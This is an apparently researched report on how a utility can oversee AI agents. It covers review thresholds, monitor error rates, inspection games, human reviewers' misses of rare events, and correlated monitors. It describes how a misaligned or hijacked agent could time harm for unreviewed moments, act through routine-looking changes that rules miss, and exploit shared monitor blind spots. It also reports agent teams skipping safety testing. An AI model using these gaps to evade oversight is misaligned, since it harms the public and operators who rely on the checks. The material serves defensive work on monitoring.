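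Whether one bad agent is reason to suspect others depends on why it went bad. Air-defence crews sometimes assume that every aircraft in a formation is hostile if one is, although a friendly fighter might be chasing an enemy. If the water company's pump agent has a flaw in its underlying model, the other four agents on that model probably have it too, and the operator is justified in suspecting all five. If an outsider hijacked the pump agent through a false report, only agents that read the report are at particular risk. Suspending all five would then mean wrongly treating up to four trustworthy agents as hostile.

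The most important difference is that nothing like an aircraft's ownership settles an agent's allegiance. A Black Hawk belonged to the US Army throughout its flight, and investigators could confirm this from the wreckage. An agent may pursue the right goal in one task and the wrong one in another, and a hijacker can redirect it halfway through a job. An inquiry may therefore never establish whether the operator was right to distrust it. Stopping the agent can also prevent investigators from getting the evidence they need, because nobody sees what it would have done next. The company could recover some of it by running the suspended agent on copied data and recording the commands it would have sent.

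For this reason, the terms "false friend" and "false foe" can be applied more reliably to actions than to agents. Engineers can usually work out whether a pump setting was dangerous, even if they can't tell what the agent was trying to do.

### Lessons an operator can still use

A utility can learn from how the military mistakes happened, although the percentages and the tank crew's habit of shooting first don't transfer. In both settings, people act quickly on incomplete information. Many of the people who fired on friendly forces lacked a fact that someone nearby had. The water company can reduce both errors by showing its control room the current maintenance schedule, the list of running agents and the reason for every refused command. It can also decide in advance what to presume about each type of command, so that frightened operators don't have to decide at 2 a.m.

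An adversary may exploit the fear of attacking friends by mistake. In January 1945, an American division in France began shelling a town before an attack, and its leading battalion reported shells landing on its own position. The gunners stopped, increased the range and started again, but shells kept falling on the battalion. The shells came from German tanks, which had waited for the barrage to begin so that the Americans would think they were hitting their own men and call it off.

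An outsider who wanted to disable the water company's pump agent could use a similar trick and send a burst of faked commands in the agent's name until the staff suspended it. Before acting against the agent, the company should check whether the suspicious commands carried proof of the agent's key. But it shouldn't overcorrect. After the trick in France, the division adopted rules requiring its gunners to finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported, which may have led to more friendly fire later.

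## Choosing when to intervene

The water company has to decide in advance how suspicious a command must look before someone holds it for review or blocks it. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to stop a harmless command and how bad it would be to let a harmful one through. How often commands cross the threshold depends on how common harmful commands are and how good the evidence is.

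### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse such decisions. It grew partly out of work on radar, whose operators had to judge whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or noise. When a monitor examines an agent's action, there are four possible results:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Hit | Miss |
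| **Harmless action** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm becomes a false foe only if it leads the company to stop the harmless action, and a miss becomes a false friend if nobody else catches the harmful action.

The theory separates the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold. Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score. The scores of harmless actions form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of harmful actions form a bell curve centred on a higher number. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The further apart the centres are, the better the evidence.

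| Distance between centres | Threshold score | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 2% |

With the centres 2 apart, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts false alarms from 16 to 2 per cent of harmless actions, but the monitor then misses half of the harmful ones. If better evidence moves the centres 3 apart, the monitor can catch 84 per cent of harmful actions while still flagging only 2 per cent of harmless ones.

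When clues became unreliable and a few friends looked or behaved like enemies, Bryant and Smith's volunteers began to demand much more evidence before shooting. Similarly, a run of odd but harmless commands from an AI agent might make control-room staff too tolerant of a harmful one, so the company should write down its thresholds for intervening.

### What each error costs

Let *F* be the cost of a false foe, *M* the cost of a false friend, and *p* the probability that an action is harmful. Intervening is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Letting the action through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its average cost is *p* × *M*. The operator should intervene when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

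*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the operator's formula.

Suppose the pump agent sends a correction during a pressure fault. Wrongly blocking it costs $30,000 and wrongly allowing it costs $2 million, so the company should block it if it is more than about 1.5 per cent likely to be harmful. If fixed limits reduce the worst loss to $200,000, the threshold rises to 13 per cent. On a quiet night, blocking a harmless change might waste only $50 of electricity, and if a harmful change could still cost $2 million, the threshold would be 0.0025 per cent. Unequal consequences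 also explain why a carrier's crew presumes an unknown aircraft is hostile while a pilot with more defences behind him does not.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. If *p* is the probability that a pump setting will burst a main, *M* is the full cost of a burst. If *p* is only the probability that the setting is wrong, and one in five wrong settings bursts a main, *M* is a fifth of that cost.

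### Reviewing an action before blocking it

The company pays for a review whether or not the action turns out to be harmful. Let *c* be the cost of a review that always prevents the loss *L*. Reviewing the action costs *c*, and letting it through costs *pL* on average, so a review is worthwhile when

*p* > *c*/*L*

This is the same rule with *F* = *c* and *M* = *L* − *c*, because even a justified review costs *c*. Users of weather forecasts face the same choice. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather, so it is worth taking when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 10 per cent.

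A review can prevent the whole loss only if the company holds the command until the review finishes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when OpenAI's monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. If a review prevents only half the loss on average, the threshold doubles to 2*c*/*L*.

The company can also block an action without reviewing it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a patient's probability of disease. Doctors should do nothing below the lower one, order a test between them, and treat without testing above the upper one. Blocking without review is cheaper for the water company when the expected cost of wrongly blocking the action, (1 − *p*)*F*, is less than the cost of a review, *c*. Suppose a review of a pump setting costs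 $50 and wrongly blocking the setting costs $5,000. The company should review the setting if *p* is between 0.0025 and 99 per cent, and block it without review above that. If the review required a $2,000 site visit, the range would narrow to between 0.1 and 60 per cent.

### A week of flags at the water company

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a week and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, close to the earlier estimate of 1.1 in 10,000. The monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones.

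| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| **Total** | **1,009** | **98,991** | **100,000** |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flags, or about 1 in 112, are correct. The monitor wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless actions, but harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

If a review costs $50 and always prevents the loss from a harmful action, checking a flagged action pays when that loss would exceed about $5,600 (112 × $50). About 1 in 99,000 unflagged actions is harmful, so checking those pays only when the loss would exceed about $4.95 million. The next table applies these rates to all five tasks.

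| Task | Loss from one harmful action | Average loss prevented by reviewing a flagged action | Average loss prevented by reviewing an unflagged action | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log summaries | $500 | $4 | Less than 1 cent | Nothing |
| Maintenance scheduling | $20,000 | $178 | $0.20 | Flagged actions |
| Server updates | $400,000 | $3,570 | $4 | Flagged actions |
| Pump settings | $2 million | $17,800 | $20 | Flagged actions |
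| Chlorine dosing | $20 million | $178,000 | $202 | Every action |

A monitor whose flags are wrong 99 per cent of the time can therefore still be well worth having, but it creates a lot of work. If $50 pays for half an hour of an engineer's time, 1,009 reviews would keep about 13 engineers busy full time. A company with fewer engineers should review every dosing command first, then flagged pump settings, then flagged server updates.

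The company has an engineer approve every server update and pump setting, which is stricter than the recommendations in the table. Reviewing an unflagged pump setting costs $50 and prevents an average loss of $20. Paying the extra $30 is reasonable during a trial, because the company needs a record of the agent's settings to decide whether to let the agent act alone.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

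The company has not measured the share of harmful actions or the monitor's error rates on its own equipment. Changing one figure at a time shows which decisions depend on it.

| Change | Flags a week | Flags that are right | Review flagged actions if the loss exceeds | Review unflagged actions if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 0.9% | $5,600 | $4.95 million |
| 1 action in 1,000 is harmful | 1,089 | 8.3% | $605 | $495,000 |
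| 1 action in 100,000 is harmful | 1,001 | 0.09% | $55,600 | $49.5 million |
| Monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 109 | 8.3% | $606 | $4.99 million |
| Monitor flags 99% of harmful actions | 1,010 | 1.0% | $5,100 | $49.5 million |
| Monitor flags 50% of harmful actions | 1,005 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $990,000 |

Reducing false alarms saves a lot of work but hardly changes how far the company can trust an unflagged action, which depends on how many harmful actions the monitor misses. The company would have to review every pump setting if the monitor caught only half of the harmful actions, or if 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the rate assumed for an untrustworthy agent.

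Log summaries do not justify a $50 review in any of these cases. The formula supports reviewing unflagged doses, but it would not if harmful actions were ten times rarer or if the monitor missed only 1 per cent of them. The company would need strong evidence for either figure before relaxing its checks on drinking water.

Published detectors can be much weaker than the hypothetical one in the water company example. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on AI agents doing airline and retail tasks. The detector caught 63 per cent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Almost every flag was correct because 87 per cent of the test runs were failures. If only 5 per cent of runs failed, 25 per cent of flags would be correct, and if 1 per cent failed, 6 per cent would be. At the water company's rate of 1 in 10,000, about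 1 flag in 1,600 would be correct, and flagged maintenance changes would no longer be worth reviewing.

Security teams have dealt with this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts at one security centre were linked to real attacks. At $50 per review, checking every alert would be worth the money only if the average attack cost more than $500,000.

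Alarms can also do more harm than good when failures are common. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors for two robot-control models that failed in 14 and 11 per cent of episodes. The monitors raised false alarms in about 7 per cent of successful episodes. Even if a monitor had caught every failure, the harm from interruptions would have outweighed the benefit once the false-alarm rate exceeded 2 to 3 per cent. The false-alarm target used to select the monitor did not account for the harm done by interrupting the robot.

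An operator that can't estimate how much harm each kind of error would do can instead set a limit on false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes both approaches. One adds up the declared benefits and harms, and the other catches as many harmful actions as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below the limit. The limit is easier to agree on, but choosing it still implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. An overall rate of 1 per cent could also hide an uneven burden, with almost no false alarms in log summaries and constant interruptions to the pump agent.

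### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same arithmetic applies when governments screen their own staff. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The report used a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supported.

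| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one catches six more spies and casts suspicion on 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. The change is worthwhile only if missing a spy is at least 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting a loyal employee. The council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

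The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail the test are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms for each correct detection far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. A monitor that has worked well in investigations after an incident may therefore perform badly when it screens ordinary work.

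Doctors can screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test because they usually have a better test for patients who test positive. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. An engineer at the water company can check whether a flagged pump setting is dangerous, but no reliable follow-up test can establish whether the agent that sent it is loyal.

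### Error rates of automated approval

AI companies now use a second model to approve or block some of their coding agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A fast filter examines each risky action, and a slower stage reconsiders anything the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

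Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions but misses on only 52 real harmful ones, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Later tests used larger sets of artificial cases. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in a study, while paid human testers blocked 13.6 per cent. On a set of attacks designed by Apollo Research, the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the check.

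OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that the system approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of actions that users had also approved. It denied the action in 90.3 per cent of artificial cases where the agent overstepped its instructions, and in 99.3 per cent of those where an outsider had planted an instruction. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the system denied seven.

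*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Anthropic's system on tasks whose scope or risk was deliberately ambiguous. The system missed 81.0 per cent of harmful actions overall. Among the actions it checked, it missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

| System and test | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
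|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast filter on real coding work | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, both stages on real coding work | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | Not reported | 11% |
| Anthropic, artificial attacks after improvements | Not reported | 7% |
| OpenAI, agent oversteps its instructions | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, planted instructions | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, actions checked | 31.9% | 70.3% |

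These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies, but they show how strongly a system's error rates depend on the work it does. If the water company got Anthropic's rates for both stages, flagged actions would be worth reviewing above about $2,500 and unflagged actions above about $2.9 million. With the rates for ambiguous tasks, it would learn very little from a flag. Requests such as "sort out the pressure in the east district" are also ambiguous, so the company can't assume it would get the better rates.

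Misses are harder to count than false alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real work.

False alarms do little harm in coding. Anthropic notes that one usually leads to a single retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. With *F* this small, a coding company can set a low threshold and block often. But when a pump agent has to find another solution during a pressure fault, the delay costs $1,000 a minute. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

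### When the agent chooses its moment

The calculation for the water company assumes that harmful actions occur at the same rate whatever the company does. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a misaligned agent or a hijacker might wait until nobody will review the command. The company could not estimate the risk at such a time from a rate of 1 in 99,000 measured over ordinary weeks.

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple version. A violator gains *g* and pays a penalty *s* if an inspector checks. An inspection costs *k*, and catching a violation is worth *r* to the inspector. If the inspector always checked, nobody would violate the rules and the inspections would be a waste. If the inspector then stopped checking, violations would pay again. The only stable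 outcome is for both sides to act at random:

- The inspector checks with probability *g*/*s*, at which a violation gains nothing on average.
- The violator breaks the rules with probability *k*/*r*, at which an inspection gains nothing on average.

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, the inspector checks 5 per cent of the time. In this model a heavier penalty lowers the inspection rate but not the violation rate, which has the same form as the review threshold *c*/*L*. If a review costs $50 and the loss is $2 million, a strategic agent would send a harmful pump setting about once in 40,000 times, just often enough for the company to break even on reviews.

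An inspector can do better by announcing a random plan and sticking to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector with only a few inspections to spread over many periods and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random plan, the opponent obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A water company that used up its month's reviews by the 20th would leave an agent that had counted them free to do harm for the rest of the month.

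Suppose the company randomly reviews 5 per cent of unflagged pump settings and holds each selected command until the review is finished. If the agent sends one setting every 15 minutes, engineers will do about 34 reviews a week, at a cost of $1,700. If an agent sends 20 harmful settings, there is a 64 per cent chance that an engineer will review at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). But a single harmful setting has a 95 per cent chance of taking effect without review. Random inspection works better against repeated small harms than against one decisive act, so the company should keep reviewing every dosing command.

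Random reviews also help estimate how many harmful actions the monitor misses, which reviews of flagged actions can't do. If engineers review 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions and find none harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful actions among unflagged ones. This is far above the assumed rate of 1 in 99,000, but it would rule out a monitor that was missing harm on a large scale.

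Inspections are much less certain to deter an AI agent. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might deter spies because people believe it works. Nobody knows whether a given model would treat being shut down as a penalty, and a hijacker may lose nothing but access to the agent. In the simple game, even constant inspection doesn't deter if the gain exceeds the penalty. The company should therefore value its reviews for the harm they stop and the evidence they provide, and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

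### Losses that nobody can price

All of these formulas require a figure for the loss, and many people would object to putting a dollar value on the poisoning of a town. The $20 million estimate for chlorine dosing includes injuries, so someone had to decide what an injury was worth. For a rare catastrophe, the calculation also multiplies two doubtful estimates, the probability and the loss.

The company often doesn't need to settle on an exact dollar value for the harm. Under the original assumptions, it should review every dosing command if the harm is valued above $4.95 million, so people who value it at $20 million and $200 million can agree on what to do. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the cut-off would be $49.5 million, and they would disagree.

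Calling the loss infinite doesn't solve the problem, because blocking an action can also cause a catastrophe. If contaminated water is about to enter the supply, stopping the agent that would shut it out could poison a town. When only *M* is infinite, *F*/(*F* + *M*) falls to zero, and the company should block any action with the slightest chance of causing the catastrophe. But when *F* is infinite too, the ratio is undefined and gives no threshold for intervening.

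Someone therefore has to make a value judgement, and engineers have no special authority to make it for the public. The National Research Council argued that elected officials or their appointees should weigh the two kinds of error in security screening, with help from decision analysis. A water company could similarly ask its regulator to approve the level of risk behind its thresholds.

An operator can also forbid certain actions outright, however unlikely harm seems and however good the agent's reasons look. Anthropic's system is designed never to approve actions in its "hard denies" category, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, users have to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. The water company might forbid its agents from switching off the low-chlorine alarm, changing the safety system's thresholds or deleting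 backups.

With a prohibition, the company doesn't have to estimate *p* and *L* for each command, and a persuasive agent can't argue its way past a locked switch. However, a prohibition is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it, and a model enforcing one may fail to recognise the forbidden action. The company should therefore enforce its few absolute rules through permissions and physical limits, and use the monitor for cases that need judgement.

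Prohibitions also block every legitimate action in the forbidden category. If they spread to ordinary work, the blocked repairs could do more harm than the prohibitions prevent. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a similar warning that overly strict rules against friendly fire could raise total casualties. Before forbidding an action, the company should name the people who can take it instead and time how long they need at night. If an agent may not close the valve that isolates a contaminated well, and the nearest engineer is 40 minutes away, the company should count that delay as a drawback of the rule.

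## Who watches the agent, and what watchers miss

The water company's thresholds assume that an engineer who reviews a harmful command always recognises it. In experiments, people looking for something rare often miss it. The software that decides which commands an engineer sees also makes mistakes. The company therefore needs a rough idea of what each watcher will miss when choosing one for a task.

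### People, rules and AI monitors

An operator can have a person read an agent's commands, write fixed rules that block certain commands, or run a second AI model that scores each command. In this comparison, an engineer's half-hour review costs $50, as before, so a five-minute look costs about $8. The cost of an AI check is a guess.

| Watcher | Speed | Coverage | Cost per command | Typical failure |
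|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Minutes | A small share of commands | $8 to $50 | Overlooks rare harm, approves out of habit |
| Fixed rule | Under a second | Every command, but only for dangers someone foresaw | Almost nothing | Misses the unforeseen, blocks unusual but legitimate work |
| AI monitor | Seconds | Every command it receives | Perhaps 1 cent | Misses harm that looks routine, may share the agent's faults |

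Fixed rules are the easiest to check, because an engineer can read one and work out what it will do. But a rule that examines pump commands would miss an agent that kept a filling pump off without sending a pump command, by editing a sensor's range in the equipment database.

An AI monitor can check a command against the maintenance schedule and the night's demand, even if nobody has written a rule for that combination. Its reliability depends heavily on the task. In different tests, automated approval systems for coding agents have missed from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent of harmful actions. A monitoring model may also be untrustworthy itself.

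AI companies rely on such monitors largely because there is too much for people to read. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers had come to depend almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The water company would face the same problem. Having AI check all 100,000 weekly actions would cost $1,000 at a cent each, while having people check them would cost $800,000 at five minutes each.

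An AI monitor's speed can also multiply its mistakes. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's output, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. If the water company's monitor wrongly accepts a faulty software package, it may do so for every server, whereas an engineer approving one server at a time might notice when the first one fails.

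### Two monitors that miss the same commands

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that, like the first, misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and an engineer reviews any command that either one flags. If the monitors' misses are independent, only 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses are fully correlated, the same 10 per cent get past both, and the second monitor catches nothing new.

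Real monitors probably fall in between. Suppose half of each monitor's misses are commands that would look ordinary to any monitor, and the other half are independent. The two monitors together then miss about 5.3 per cent of harmful actions. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this only to about 5.0 per cent, because it would also miss the commands that look ordinary.

The difference affects how the company should treat commands that neither monitor flags. With 10 harmful actions a week, and false alarms that are independent in every case, the figures are:

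| How the misses are related | Harmful actions both miss | Average loss prevented by reviewing an unflagged dosing command |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 every 10 weeks | $20 |
| Half shared | 1 every 2 weeks | $107 |
| Fully correlated | 1 a week | $204 |

A review costs $50. If the company wrongly assumed the monitors were independent, it would stop reviewing unflagged dosing commands even though it should keep checking them all. It would also have about 2,000 flags a week to review instead of 1,009, because each monitor raises its own false alarms.

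The company could instead act only when both monitors flag a command. If the monitors' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms to about 10 a week but miss 19 per cent of harmful actions. This might suit blocking commands without review, where each false alarm stops useful work.

Two monitors are more likely to fail together if they run on the same model or rely on the same information. Two monitors that relied on the contractor's false report about a flushing job would both have accepted the command that burst the main, even if different vendors had built them. A simple rule based on the pressure sensors could have caught the command. The company should therefore choose a second monitor that uses different evidence, which may help more than choosing one from a different AI vendor.

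A human reviewer can also come to make the same mistakes as a monitor, much as wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists. An engineer who first reads "consistent with scheduled flushing" in the monitor's explanation may never check whether the schedule lists any flushing. The company could ask engineers to record their own judgement before they see the explanation, though this would slow reviews.

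### Why people miss rare events

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

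Later experiments found the same pattern in many kinds of search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the effect also appears in radiologists and airport security officers, so training doesn't remove it. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

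People miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Habit can also contribute. Someone who almost always answers "nothing there" may start giving that answer before finishing the search, just as an engineer who approves nearly every command may start clicking "approve" too soon.

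Searchers may also change how much evidence they require. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in this threshold.

The obvious remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on performance, helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* found that motivation and false feedback reduced the effect, but a utility that gave its engineers false feedback could hardly expect them to trust its other reports.

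These experiments mostly involve looking at pictures, whereas an engineer reviewing a pump setting has to think about pressure, demand and the state of the pipes, so the miss rates may be different. But correct flags are about as rare at the water company as targets were in Wolfe's experiment. About 0.9 per cent of the company's flags are correct, and Wolfe's searchers missed 30 per cent of targets when targets appeared 1 per cent of the time.

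People approving an AI agent's actions may do much worse. In the Anthropic study of planted dangerous commands, paid testers blocked 13.6 per cent of them. But the testers were reviewing coding commands, and an engineer who knows a monitor has flagged a pump setting may well look harder.

### Two reviewers or two hundred

If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day, the company needs about two full-time reviewers to check its 1,009 weekly flags, or 200 to check all 100,000 actions. Each of the two flag reviewers would see four or five harmful actions a week, while each of the 200 would see one about every 20 weeks. The low-prevalence effect would probably make the larger team less attentive.

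A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day has less than five minutes for each, whereas the earlier estimate of 13 engineers allowed half an hour. Suppose these quicker reviews miss 30 per cent of harmful commands, the same share of targets that Wolfe's searchers missed.

| Share of harmful flagged commands that reviewers catch | Harmful actions stopped each week | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
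| 100%, as assumed so far | 9 | 1 |
| 70%, as in Wolfe's rare-target search | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 13.6%, as with the paid testers | 1.2 | 8.8 |

The company would stop 63 per cent of harmful actions with quick reviews, instead of 90 per cent. If a full review catches everything, the extra $42 it costs prevents a further average loss of more than $5,000 on a flagged pump setting, but only about $53 on a flagged maintenance change. The company should therefore give pump settings the full half hour and could reasonably give most maintenance changes a quick review. Hurried reviewers may also reject harmless commands. If they rejected 2 per cent of the false alarms, they would stop about 20 harmless actions a week.

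The agents work at night, but two full-time reviewers cover only 80 of the week's 168 hours. A command that the monitor holds on Saturday evening could wait until Monday. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least four full-time people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. The reviewer on duty would receive six flags an hour on average, which leaves ten minutes for each.

The company's rule that an engineer approves every pump setting is harder to staff. If the agent proposes a setting every 15 minutes and each review takes half an hour, two engineers must always be on duty, which requires more than eight full-time staff. With only one on duty, the queue would grow all night unless that engineer started approving settings faster. The company would do better to have the agent propose fewer settings than to rely on one engineer to check them all.

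Security staff can miss real alerts when there are too many false ones. In a 2026 test, CISA staff posed as intruders at a government body and a water utility, both of which had volunteered. At the government body, the testers broke into several computers, then read the security team's email and watched alerts arrive that nobody acted on. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings, had hidden the real ones. The water utility's staff isolated three compromised computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

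WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), an analysis for the water industry, credits utility staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, rather than a bigger budget. Two organisations are too few to separate these causes, and the intruders were people, not AI agents. Even the utility's fastest response would be too slow to stop a pump setting that bursts a main within seconds.

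The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detectors tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impostor until something clearly abnormal happens. Someone who used a stolen credential only for routine-looking changes would set off few alarms at either organisation.

### When every agent leaves safety to another

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents working together watch each other by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Each software team had one manager and eight programmers. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement for each model.

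In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose which requirement to miss.

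Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower in teams than alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. When the job was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from how a team did on another job.

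Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours explained 84 per cent of a single agent's average advantage, which fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points after accounting for them. The link was weaker for news recommendations, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

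| Arrangement for the sepsis job | Gain in cases caught over the plain team, in points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5, possibly by chance | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers, the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change anyone's work. Before dividing up the job, the manager also wrote a safety document stating what the whole system had to achieve. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

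The evidence has some weaknesses. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had ended, which could have influenced the labels, although it had to support each one with quotations. The study covered only Claude models, and the agents wrote software and proposals instead of running equipment. The safety score counted only missed sepsis cases, so a program that treated every patient would have scored 100 per cent. Some of the improvement probably came from treating more healthy people to avoid missing sepsis cases.

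The water company could have the same problem with its five tasks. Its scheduling agent might postpone a pump's overhaul for a month while the pump agent runs that pump harder than usual. Each change could be within its agent's limits and look harmless to a monitor that examined only one task, so someone has to be responsible for their combined effect.

Giving a safety lead the power to change everything, as in the study, would undo the company's work to keep each agent's permissions narrow. The company could instead name the engineer in charge of each shift as the lead, with authority to hold any agent's commands. An AI agent could help by reading the plans for all five tasks and reporting conflicts, without permission to send commands. Human teams need a named lead too. WaterISAC reports that when CISA tested a government body, staff there were unsure who had the authority to act.

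### Testing monitors with planted cases

Random reviews of unflagged actions put only a loose limit on how many harmful actions a monitor misses. The company can learn more by planting commands it knows are harmful and counting how many the monitor flags. If it plants 100 harmful pump settings and the monitor misses 10, the true miss rate for settings like those could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 planted settings without a miss. It also has to run ordinary commands through the monitor, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted command.

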